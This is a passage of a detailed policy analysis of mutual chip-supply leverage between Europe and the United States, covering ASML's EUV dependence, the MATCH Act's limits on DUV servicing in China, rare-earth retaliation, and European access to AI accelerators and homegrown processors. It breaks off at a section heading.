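American institutions also helped develop the technology. In 1997 American chip companies led by Intel joined three US national laboratories in a consortium called EUV LLC, which did much of the early research. Intel, TSMC and Samsung later invested in ASML to fund the work during the years before it made money.

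Chip factories rely on Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron for most steps other than printing. KLA alone has more than half the market for inspection and measurement. A factory with only European tools could print the finest lines in the world but would struggle to etch them or find out why a chip had failed, while a factory with only American tools could not print them at all. Both would also need Japanese suppliers. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist, and a handful of Japanese companies make the resist.

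### Who in Europe could order a stop

The Dutch government has the most direct power. An EU general authorisation currently lets companies send most controlled equipment to the United States without an individual licence. The Netherlands could impose its own licence requirement, as it did for some DUV machines in 2023, and then refuse the licences. Germany could block direct shipments of spare mirrors and lasers to Arizona, but it has much less say over shipments to ASML's headquarters, because they stay within the EU.

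The EU as a whole could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It allows the EU to restrict exports to a country that uses trade or investment pressure to force a change in policy. Member states must first decide by a qualified majority that coercion has taken place, and the procedure is likely to take months. French President Emmanuel Macron called for using the law in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland. Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the EU began the procedure.

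The Dutch government has shown that it will intervene in a chip company. In September 2025 it took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant, and within weeks European carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The United States could retaliate with much more than a block on cheap components.

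### How fast output would fall

A ban on new machines would work slowly. TSMC has already equipped its first Arizona factory and is installing equipment in the second, so a ban in early 2027 would mainly affect the third, which isn't due to produce chips until the end of the decade. TSMC might also try to move machines from Taiwan, though a Dutch licence could forbid that.

A ban on servicing would hurt American factories sooner. EUV machines need frequent maintenance, including new droplet generators and clean collector mirrors, and ASML's engineers help keep each machine's patterns aligned. Goujon and colleagues write that the foreign tools in Chinese factories would degrade and eventually fail without servicing and spare parts. American factories would face the same problem, and the EUV machines they rely on are more delicate than China's DUV machines.

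The rate of decline is hard to estimate, since it depends on stocks of parts and on how much of the work customers' own technicians can do. If a factory lost 5% of its EUV machines each month, it would have 74% of them after six months and 54% after a year. If it lost 15% each month, it would have 38% after six months and 14% after a year. Technicians could slow the losses by taking parts from broken machines. Almost every wafer passes through these machines many times, so unless the factory had spare EUV capacity, its output would fall at about the same rate.

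The fastest option would be to switch the machines off. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Using that ability against an ally's factories would do lasting damage to ASML, because every customer would have to consider that ASML might disable its machines too.

### What Washington could do in return

The simplest response would be to stop exports of EUV light sources from San Diego. ASML could finish the machines for which it already had sources, but could then ship no more to anyone. BIS could also restrict sales of American chipmaking equipment to European factories, or of AI accelerators to European data centres. For machines already in Arizona, the president could try to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies in the United States to put certain orders first. This could keep some machines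 running for a while, because ASML's American subsidiaries employ thousands of people and keep parts near their customers, but it would not provide new Zeiss mirrors.

Most of these measures would hurt the United States too. Without light sources from San Diego, TSMC could not expand in Taiwan, where it makes most of the chips for American AI companies.

Europe's position has a similar weakness. TSMC's Arizona operations bring in only about 3% of its revenue, and more than 90% of its capacity is in Taiwan, so Nvidia would lose little of its supply if Europe cut off only the factories on American soil. Intel would suffer far more, since most of its advanced production is in the United States. To threaten American AI development, Europe would have to stop servicing TSMC's machines in Taiwan, which would also cut off the chips that European companies and data centres use.

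Europe's leverage is therefore better suited to deterrence than to winning concessions. It gives Washington a strong reason not to cut Europe off from chips or push ASML too far, as bills like the MATCH Act might. But a European threat to stop American chipmaking over an ordinary tariff dispute would not be very credible, because carrying it out would cost Europe more than most tariffs. The threat would also be less useful if the United States found another way to print chips.

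### xLight and Substrate

Two American start-ups are working on alternatives, and the AI Futures Project considers efforts of this kind to be at an early stage. xLight, based in California, wants to replace the light source in ASML's machines. It plans to use a free-electron laser, which accelerates electrons to almost the speed of light and sends them past a row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons wiggle from side to side and emit light with a wavelength of

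λ = (d / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

where d is the distance over which the magnet pattern repeats, γ is the electrons' energy divided by their energy at rest, and K measures the strength of the magnets. With d at 3 centimetres and K at 1, electrons of about 660 million electronvolts produce the 13.5 nm light that ASML's machines use.

This light source uses no tin, so there is no tin debris to dull the mirrors, and raising the accelerator's energy would give shorter wavelengths. xLight says one accelerator could supply light to as many as 20 ASML machines. A factory would need a second accelerator as a backup, because a single fault could stop all 20 machines.

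Research laboratories have run free-electron lasers at these wavelengths for years, but nobody has shown that one can run almost without interruption in a chip factory. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, which planned to build a prototype in Albany, New York, and to print its first wafers in 2028. Even if xLight succeeded completely, the factory would still depend on ASML and Zeiss. xLight's laser would replace Trumpf's laser and the San Diego source, and the San Diego source is Washington's best means of retaliating against Europe.

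Substrate, a San Francisco company, is trying to replace ASML's machines altogether. It uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. When the company emerged from secrecy in October 2025, it had raised $100 million and published images of patterns with features of about 12 nm, which it compared to the 2 nm generation of chips. It said it would start making chips in its own factories in 2028.

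The images show that Substrate can print fine patterns, but researchers had done that with X-rays decades earlier. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s but never brought it into mass production, partly because the masks were hard to make. A chip factory also has to align dozens of layers, keep defects rare and process more than 100 wafers an hour. Substrate had not shown a working chip when it announced its plans. ASML took 18 years to get from that stage to commercial chips with EUV. Substrate can learn from that work and has better software, but it is also trying to become a foundry, which makes volume production in 2028 very unlikely.

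## The dispute over ASML's sales and servicing in China

ASML's dispute with Washington is about its customers in China. Those customers brought ASML €27 billion over three years, or between 26% and 36% of its revenue, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Until now the United States has limited this business mainly by persuading the Dutch government to restrict it. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would instead give the Dutch government a deadline.

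### From EUV to older DUV machines

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government blocked the first sale at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's better immersion DUV models. A month later the United States claimed jurisdiction over two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if they were going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for both models on 7 September 2024, and ASML has since applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export them.

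The Dutch government can still approve these sales, and its rules contain no general ban on maintaining machines in Chinese factories, as Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) explains. In a 2025 investigation, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act) in April 2026. The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has one set of restrictions for certain tools and another for certain factories.

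The restrictions on tools apply throughout China and cover every immersion DUV machine, however old, along with cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition tools and the machines that etch and fill vertical channels through silicon. Officials would add any other equipment that China doesn't make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines that test strictly, so Chinese toolmakers would have to meet 75% of demand with machines that foreign chipmakers would use as willingly as the market leader's.

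The restrictions on factories cover nearly all equipment and parts, including simple ones. They apply to Chinese plants that make advanced chips and to every plant run by SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory maker YMTC. They also cover Chinese toolmakers, so these companies could not buy foreign components for their own machines. Factories that foreign companies already own in China, such as Samsung's, are exempt.

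Both bills define servicing broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether done at the factory or remotely.

Allied countries would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, American officials would have to apply US controls to equipment made by those countries' companies. A foreign machine would fall under American law if it had any controlled American content, or if it contained a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. Officials could also restrict the use of essential components, which would leave ASML vulnerable because it makes light sources in San Diego.

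The bill's terms changed several times during the year. In April, Michael Baumgartner, its House sponsor, offered a softer version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June, he proposed similar terms for the annual defence bill.

| Version | Time for allies to match | Servicing of covered factories | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | 150 days | Licence required, with a policy of denial | After five years |
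| Senate bill, 13 April | 150 days | Licence required, with a policy of denial | No date |
| House substitute, April | 240 days | Licence required | After five years |
| Defence bill, 8 December | 150 days | Licence required | After five years |

On 8 December the House and Senate released drafts of the defence bill with identical export-control provisions. Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, reports that the provisions combine the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote within days and that the three measures gained support after the revelations about Jensen Huang and the former Megaspeed executive.

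If the bill became law on 31 December, the allies' deadline would be 30 May 2027. Chinese factories would have the five months in between to stock up on machines and spare parts.

### Why servicing matters as much as sales

A ban on new machines would come late, because China already has many. Chinese factories had imported about 343 of ASML's immersion machines by early 2026, according to an estimate cited by Huxiu. About 270 are NXT:1980i models, 28 are more advanced and 45 are NXT:1970i or older. The estimate adds up imports over the years, so some machines may no longer be running. ASML's China president gave a much higher total in 2023, close to 1,400 machines, but that figure included older "dry" lithography machines and measuring equipment.

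CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but the machines they already own need servicing. A lithography machine must position patterns to within a few nanometres, and it slowly drifts out of alignment. Its light source, lenses and wafer stage need new parts on a schedule, and its software needs updates when the factory changes its process. Chinese technicians can do routine maintenance, but they rely on ASML to calibrate the core modules and diagnose difficult faults. IO+ reports that yields would start to fall 12 to 18 months after ASML stopped servicing the machines.

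It is less clear that this would stop production of AI chips, because they need so few of the machines. At the speed and running time assumed earlier for Chinese machines, one machine supports about 2,300 wafers a month at 7 nm, so the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC can process would take only 20 machines. Suppose 15% of China's immersion machines failed every month without ASML's help:

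343 × 0.85¹² = 49 machines after a year

49 × 2,304 = 113,000 wafers a month

That is still two and a half times SMIC's 7 nm capacity, and technicians could take parts from the broken machines. But the surviving machines would be spread among competing companies, and moving one requires recalibration, which ASML would no longer do. Some would also become too imprecise for 7 nm multipatterning while remaining good enough for simpler chips. The Chinese government could still give AI chips priority, so a servicing ban would probably hurt China's production of ordinary chips and memory first.

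The bill's provision on vertical-channel tools is less discussed but could do more to limit Chinese accelerators. CXMT needs these tools to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the scarcest part of a Chinese accelerator, and it still buys some of its HBM equipment from Japan.

The effect of the servicing clause also depends on how officials apply it. A licence requirement is close to a ban if the policy is to deny applications. Without such a policy, the Commerce Department could approve routine repairs and refuse upgrades, or change its approach with each round of trade talks.

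### The sponsors' case and the European objections

The bill's Senate sponsors want to close two gaps, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). Rules aimed at particular companies let China buy through subsidiaries and front companies, and allied firms can sell and service equipment that American firms cannot. The Select Committee's figures are evidence of the second gap, since foreign toolmakers earned substantially more from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its controls on American toolmakers. The five largest toolmakers together earned $38 billion in China in 2024, or 39% of their revenue.

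John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, also argues that ASML will lose the market anyway, because China will use ASML's machines to build an industry that pushes the company out. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers DUV lithography the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control.

The Dutch government has imposed several limits on exports to China, but it objects to another country setting them. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government prefers to decide case by case, and thinks controls work better when countries agree with them. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, also finds it inconsistent that Washington wants tighter limits on Dutch machines while allowing sales of powerful American AI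 chips to China. He told parliament that under the bill ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, similarly said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on each other, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Germany has a direct interest too, since Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines.

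The Dutch first tried, with the European Commission, Germany and France, to keep the MATCH Act out of the defence bill. This effort had failed by 8 December, though Sjoerdsma flew to Washington the next day for a last attempt. Their fallback is to ask the administration not to enforce the law. Non-enforcement would be difficult for the provisions that order officials to issue regulations, but easier for decisions on individual licences.

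### What ASML could lose

China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion. ASML expects the share to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

The most common estimate is that a full ban on selling and servicing immersion machines in China would cost ASML 14% to 15% of its revenue and 16% to 17% of its operating profit. Huxiu attributes these figures to Bank of America, while IO+ attributes them to ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen. Based on 2025 revenue, ASML would lose €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion in revenue a year.

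Estimates of the loss from servicing alone are usually $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and IO+ gives an upper limit of $9 billion if ASML lost all its Chinese sales. The loss would hurt ASML but not threaten its survival, particularly while AI companies' demand for chips keeps its other customers expanding.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese machines?

Dassen said in October that the MATCH Act would make China develop competing technology faster. ASML has a financial interest in that argument, and the history of Chinese policy partly contradicts it. In 2015, four years before the Dutch blocked the first EUV sale, a Chinese government roadmap already set targets for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The Select Committee counts about $100 billion in three rounds of China's national chip fund, the first in 2014. It argues that Chinese toolmakers may already have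 as much money as they can use, so a ban would not increase investment much.

ASML's argument is stronger when applied to customers. A ban would force Chinese factories to use domestic lithography machines, which would give Chinese toolmakers the production experience they lack. But Beijing's quota for Chinese equipment is already pushing factories toward domestic tools. A ban would therefore speed up that shift, perhaps by a year or two, though nobody has good evidence for a number.

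Supporters of the bill might accept that. Forecasts put large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese DUV machines in the early or mid-2030s, and the MATCH Act would expire around the end of 2031, so it would restrict China during most of the years when China has no good substitute.

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argues that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, other technicians would soon take over the repairs and keep them running, and China would keep those skills even if American policy changed. There is a market in second-hand parts, and Chinese engineers have practice taking ASML's machines apart. Independent technicians would probably struggle most with the accuracy that 7 nm chips require. But Fouquet is right that the United States and its allies can use the threat of ending servicing only once. If they ended it now, they would have less to threaten China with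 in a more serious crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

### Rare earths and other retaliation

ASML has warned Dutch members of parliament that China could retaliate. It would most likely do so through rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many other products. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, including the kind in the motors that position wafers in ASML's machines.

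China used this power twice in 2025. In April, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It issued licences slowly, and within two months carmakers in several countries had to stop some production lines. In October, shortly after BIS issued its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced much broader controls. They would have required licences even for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and China would have reviewed applications for uses in advanced chips case by case. Within weeks the two sides suspended the BIS rule and China's October controls for a year, but the April licence requirements remained.

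The October episode is the closest precedent for the MATCH Act, because China's threat led the United States to suspend an export control. Controls set by law would be harder to trade away. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that no future administration could reverse the Act's controls on its own. This could discourage China from retaliating, since the president would have less to offer in return, but it could also make a conflict last longer.

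China might direct its retaliation at the Netherlands, which has less to retaliate with than the United States. China did so with some success in the Nexperia dispute of 2025. Decrees it adopted in 2026 also let it severely punish foreign companies that drop contracts because of another country's sanctions. ASML could face penalties in China if it stopped servicing a Chinese customer because of American law, and in the United States if it continued.

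Restricting rare-earth exports for leverage would encourage China's customers to find substitutes, the same drawback Fouquet sees in a servicing ban. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in the American rare-earth miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines and magnet factories take years to build, and the MATCH Act's deadline would arrive in months.

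## Europe's access to American chips and its own chip projects

European AI developers depend on American accelerators even more than Chinese developers do, because Europe has no equivalent of Huawei. But the Europeans can buy as many as they can afford and Nvidia can deliver. The US government has tried to limit sales to EU countries only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped before companies had to comply with most of it.

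### The quotas of January 2025

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) lists ten of the EU's 27 members among the allies that could buy chips almost freely under the rule: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 got quotas: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia.

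Each of the 17 got the rule's standard quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for three years. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS would have approved licences by default up to that total and refused them beyond it. A government could double its quota by agreeing on security rules with Washington, and a company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 H100-class chips.

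The quotas were generous for what these countries were building at the time. By March 2025 the EU had chosen 13 sites for "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that serve companies and researchers, and six of them were in quota countries. Such a centre typically has a few thousand accelerators. But the EU was also planning "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. With Nvidia's B200, one of these would come to

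100,000 × 36,000 = 3.6 billion TPP

which is more than four times a country's quota for the whole three years.

The exemption also depended on where a buyer had its headquarters. A company based in Tallinn would have needed a licence even for a data centre in Frankfurt, while a German competitor would not. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, objected to this kind of division within the EU's single market. In Poland, PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* warned that quota countries might have to import the most advanced AI models, and that companies from exempt countries would build fewer data centres there.

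The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, released the day BIS issued the rule, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Officials and researchers also worried about how the rule would affect plans to train models on European supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). Washington said it judged countries by whether they had measures to prevent diversion and an AI industry that was unlikely to threaten American security, which doesn't obviously explain why the rule treated Portugal differently from Spain. DIGITIMES relayed guesses that BIS was worried about some leaders' pro-Russian views, or about countries close enough to America's rivals to serve as intermediaries.

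### The rules for European buyers now

The United States requires a licence to send the most powerful chips to certain countries, but no EU member is among them, so a European company can usually order these chips like any other product. The two main exceptions both concern China.

As written, the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent covers Sweden's Volvo Cars, which is majority-owned by China's Geely. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to European data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to customers headquartered in China, but it changed very little for most European buyers. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects Europeans to keep buying Nvidia chips and thinks the greater danger is Chinese retaliation if the US government forces ASML to stop servicing its machines in China.

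In a trade agreement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. That would pay for a million B300s at $40,000 each, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, though some of the money would go on servers and networking. The promise isn't binding, and private companies would have to buy most of the chips, which the Commission can't force them to do. In return, the United States said only that it would try to facilitate the exports once the EU had adopted suitable security requirements.

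### How much computing power Europe has

Epoch AI's incomplete database of large AI clusters put about 5% of the world's capacity in the EU in 2025, compared with about 75% in the United States and 15% in China. If the EU also had 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of that year, it had about one million.

European companies own less than that, because many of the chips in Europe belong to American companies or serve them. At Sines in Portugal, for example, the British company Nscale agreed to supply Microsoft with about 12,600 B300s. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. China has 5%, which leaves less than a quarter for everyone else, including smaller American cloud companies, the Gulf states, Japan and Europe.

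The largest public system is JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators of the H100's generation. The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, borrowed $830 million in 2026 to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 B300s. The table shows how long each system would take to complete the example training run of 5×10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation.

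| System | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Days for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 24,000 | 604 |
| Mistral, near Paris | 13,800 | 35,000 | 416 |
| One gigafactory, if built with B300s | 100,000 | 252,000 | 58 |

Neither existing system can realistically do such a run, and JUPITER also has to serve climate scientists, physicists and many other users. A gigafactory could do it in two months. The EU plans four or five gigafactories, with €20 billion in public and private investment, but so far there are mostly just bids to build them. Jon Peddie Research describes a consortium whose first site should open during 2027. Its first two sites would have 42 megawatts of electrical capacity, and it hopes eventually to exceed 400. At about 2 kilowatts per accelerator, 42 megawatts is enough for 21,000 B300s and 400 megawatts for 200,000.

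Mistral is expanding faster. It is spending €1.2 billion on a data center in Sweden that should open in 2027, and it aims to have 200 megawatts of computing capacity across Europe by the end of that year. That would give one European company enough Nvidia chips to train large models.

European companies depend on American suppliers for cloud services as well as chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, and all European providers together have about 15%. Public buyers also use American suppliers. In March 2026, for example, the EU's supercomputing body ordered a new AI system for Stuttgart from the American company HPE (EuroHPC JU (2026)). In June the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and would set sovereignty requirements for cloud providers in sensitive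 sectors, according to Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026). In the short run, tripling capacity would mean buying many more American chips.

### What an American cutoff would do

Washington would face few legal obstacles to cutting off the EU's supply of American AI chips. BIS would add the EU's members to the destinations that need a licence and announce a policy of denying applications. Export-control rules are exempt from the usual public consultation, so the change could apply on the day BIS published it. BIS could move even faster by writing to Nvidia and AMD, as it did to Nvidia about the A100 in 2022 and the H20 in 2025. The foreign direct product rule would cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Europe.

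Deliveries of new chips would then stop within days, and no other supplier could replace them. The other large suppliers of accelerators are American too, apart from Huawei, which can't meet demand even in China. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break American law.

Chips already in Europe would keep working. Nvidia says its accelerators have no kill switch. European owners would lose access to repairs, spare parts and probably Nvidia software updates, so their clusters would slowly shrink as chips failed. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. If every such fault permanently disabled one accelerator, which is too pessimistic, the cluster would lose about 9% of its chips a year and still have 75% after three years.

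Europe would lose rented computing capacity faster, though cutting it off is legally harder because export rules cover shipments rather than remote use. The president could declare a national emergency and forbid the rentals under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The Remote Access Security Act, if it passed, would provide another legal way to block access. American cloud companies would have to obey in their European data centres as well. European governments might try to take over those data centres, but the software that runs them comes from the United States.

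The effect on training would therefore depend on who owns the chips. A start-up that rents from Amazon could lose its training run the same day. Mistral could keep training at its current scale for years, since it trained Mistral Large 3 on only 3,000 H200s and now owns far more computing power than that. But it would fall behind, because its site near Paris can carry out only about 22% of the example run in 90 days. If leading runs grew fourfold a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI has measured, that share would fall to about 5% of a leading run after one year and 1.4% after two.

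If the cutoff also covered American AI models, Europeans who now use ChatGPT or Claude would turn to Mistral's models or to Chinese open-weight ones. Those models would have to run on accelerators already in Europe, leaving fewer for training. I expect this would reduce training before hardware failures did.

The US government could also do much of this damage without a ban. Accelerators are scarce, so slow export licensing, or a law that put American customers first, would leave European buyers waiting behind others.

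### How likely a cutoff is

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Europeans, from its Fable and Mythos models. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, considers the resulting alarm overblown. Reiners describes the order as a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), with export controls the only tool available. Reiners also argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting down the services of the country's most profitable companies.

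A deliberate cutoff seems unlikely for other reasons too. It would permanently push European customers towards other suppliers, and Washington wants European help against China. Europe could also retaliate by withholding ASML's machines and servicing, which would badly hurt both sides.

The June order still weakens the argument from self-interest, because the government shut off a profitable service to customers in allied countries, if only briefly. A European hospital or bank that loses access has the same problem whatever the motive. The Diffusion Rule, which was meant to control where large clusters were built and to prevent diversion to China, also imposed quotas on 17 EU members as a side effect. A future restriction on Europe seems more likely to be a side effect of another policy than a plan to stop European AI.

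The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June 2026, but has failed to get guaranteed access to chips and models. Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, made this his first request in Washington and came back with nothing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, argued in June in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires".

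Europe can prepare for a cutoff without replacing Nvidia. The cheapest protection is for European companies to own more of the chips they use, since they could keep using installed chips after a cutoff but might lose access to rented ones. A hundred thousand B300s would cost about $4 billion, a small fraction of the price of an advanced chip factory. They would lose most of their value within a few years, so Europe would have to keep buying new ones, but it needs the computing power anyway.

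### European processors

Europe's own processors are a much longer-term protection. The table lists the main projects, with a dash where no figure is confirmed.

| Project | Purpose | Process and foundry | Main funding | Status | Meant for training large models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiPearl Rhea1 | Central processor for supercomputers and servers | 6 nm, TSMC | €130 million first round, plus EU and French support | First deliveries in September 2026 | No |
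| Axelera Europa | Inference accelerator | – | Over €200 million in February 2026 | First servers due in December 2026 | No |
| VSORA Jotunn8 | Inference accelerator | 5 nm, TSMC | $46 million in 2025 | Final design sent to TSMC in October 2025 | No |
| Openchip | Accelerator for supercomputing and AI | – | About €111 million from Spain | In development | Partly |
| DARE | Three processors based on RISC-V | – | €240 million | First phase runs to 2028 | Partly |

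Rhea1, from the French company SiPearl, has come furthest. SiPearl first switched the chip on in May 2026, five years late according to *Europe’s first homegrown server CPU powers on after five-year delay* (van Gerven, 2026). The first chips for JUPITER followed on 22 September, according to SiPearl's *Press corner*. Rhea1 has 80 cores designed by the British company Arm and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to SiPearl's *Rhea1 brought to life, one giant leap for EU sovereignty* (2026), customers want it partly because it has no back door or kill switch.

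But Rhea1 is a central processor, the part of a server that runs the operating system and feeds data to the accelerators. Each core has two engines that can each handle sixteen 16-bit numbers at once. If the cores run at 2.5 gigahertz, an assumption, the chip's peak speed is

80 × 2 × 16 × 2 × 2.5 billion = 12.8 trillion operations per second

where the second 2 is there because each step is a multiplication and an addition. Special matrix instructions might double this. An H100 is 77 times as fast as the basic figure, and JUPITER will still do its AI training on Nvidia's chips.

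The next version, Rhea2, will be less European because it will rely largely on a design by the Taiwanese company Alcor Micro, according to LeMagIT's *Processeur 100% européen* (2026). SiPearl also needs Taiwanese manufacturers to build servers around its chips (Wang and Chen, *SiPearl turns to Taiwan ODMs to bring Rhea-based servers to market*, 2026).

The Dutch company Axelera makes AI accelerators. In February 2026 it raised more than €200 million, a large sum for a European chip start-up (European Innovation Council (2026)). Its Europa chip performs 629 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, about a third of the H100's speed, but its memory delivers only 200 gigabytes per second, according to Converge Digest. It can read a 70-gigabyte model about three times a second, compared with 48 times for an H100. Europa therefore suits smaller models, cameras and factory equipment better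 than a large chatbot. Axelera sells cards with up to four of the chips and 256 gigabytes of memory.

In December 2026 SiPearl and Axelera announced a server that combines their chips. They expected the first deliveries within days and wider availability in 2027, but gave no price, according to GeekRadar's *SiPearl and Axelera pair European chip designs in an AI inference server* (2026). They have not yet shown how fast the complete system runs a real application.

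VSORA's Jotunn8 is the most ambitious of the inference chips. The French company lists 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, the same as Nvidia's B300. But to make the chip in quantity, VSORA has to buy high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in a sold-out market, competing with customers that have thousands of times its budget.

DARE and Openchip are the only projects that might lead to a European training chip. DARE, short for Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe, began in March 2025 under the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. It uses RISC-V, an instruction set that chip designers can use without a license. Openchip, a Barcelona company, is designing DARE's vector accelerator, which would handle scientific computing and some AI training. Axelera is designing DARE's inference chip, Titania, and the German company Codasip was assigned to design the general-purpose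 processor.

DARE's €240 million budget is small for developing three advanced chips. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in its 2025 fiscal year, or the equivalent of DARE's budget about every eight days. Even if all three chips arrive on time in 2028, developers would still need software that can keep tens of thousands of them working together. Huawei has found this difficult with far more money and engineers than DARE has.

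### Chip factories in Europe

The EU produces less than 10% of the world's chips and is "almost entirely dependent" on the United States and Asia for those below 5 nm, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The main exception is a factory at Leixlip in Ireland that uses EUV machines to make server processors, but it belongs to Intel, an American company, which decides what it produces.

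Intel also planned a €30 billion factory at Magdeburg in Germany, which would have brought a newer process to the EU. Germany offered almost €10 billion in aid. Intel postponed the project in 2024, when it was losing money, and cancelled it in July 2025.

The largest new project still under way is a plant in Dresden. TSMC owns 70% of it, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. The plant will cost more than €10 billion, half of it German state aid, and should start production by the end of 2027. It will make 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm chips, mainly for cars and industrial equipment, at a planned rate of 40,000 wafers a month.

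Dresden could make an older kind of accelerator, like Nvidia's V100, which was released in 2017 and built on TSMC's 12 nm process. A V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the example run would take about 1.3 million of them. Each die covers 815 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about 63, and about 28 of those would work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The run would therefore need some 46,000 wafers, a tenth of what Dresden could process in a year.

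Making the silicon would be easier than supplying the power, memory and packaging. The chips alone would draw about 390 megawatts, compared with 113 for H100s doing the same work, and they would need more than five million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which no European company makes. Europe also lacks large-scale advanced packaging. TSMC would still make the chips with American equipment, so a US government order could apply to the Dresden plant too.

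### The two Chips Acts

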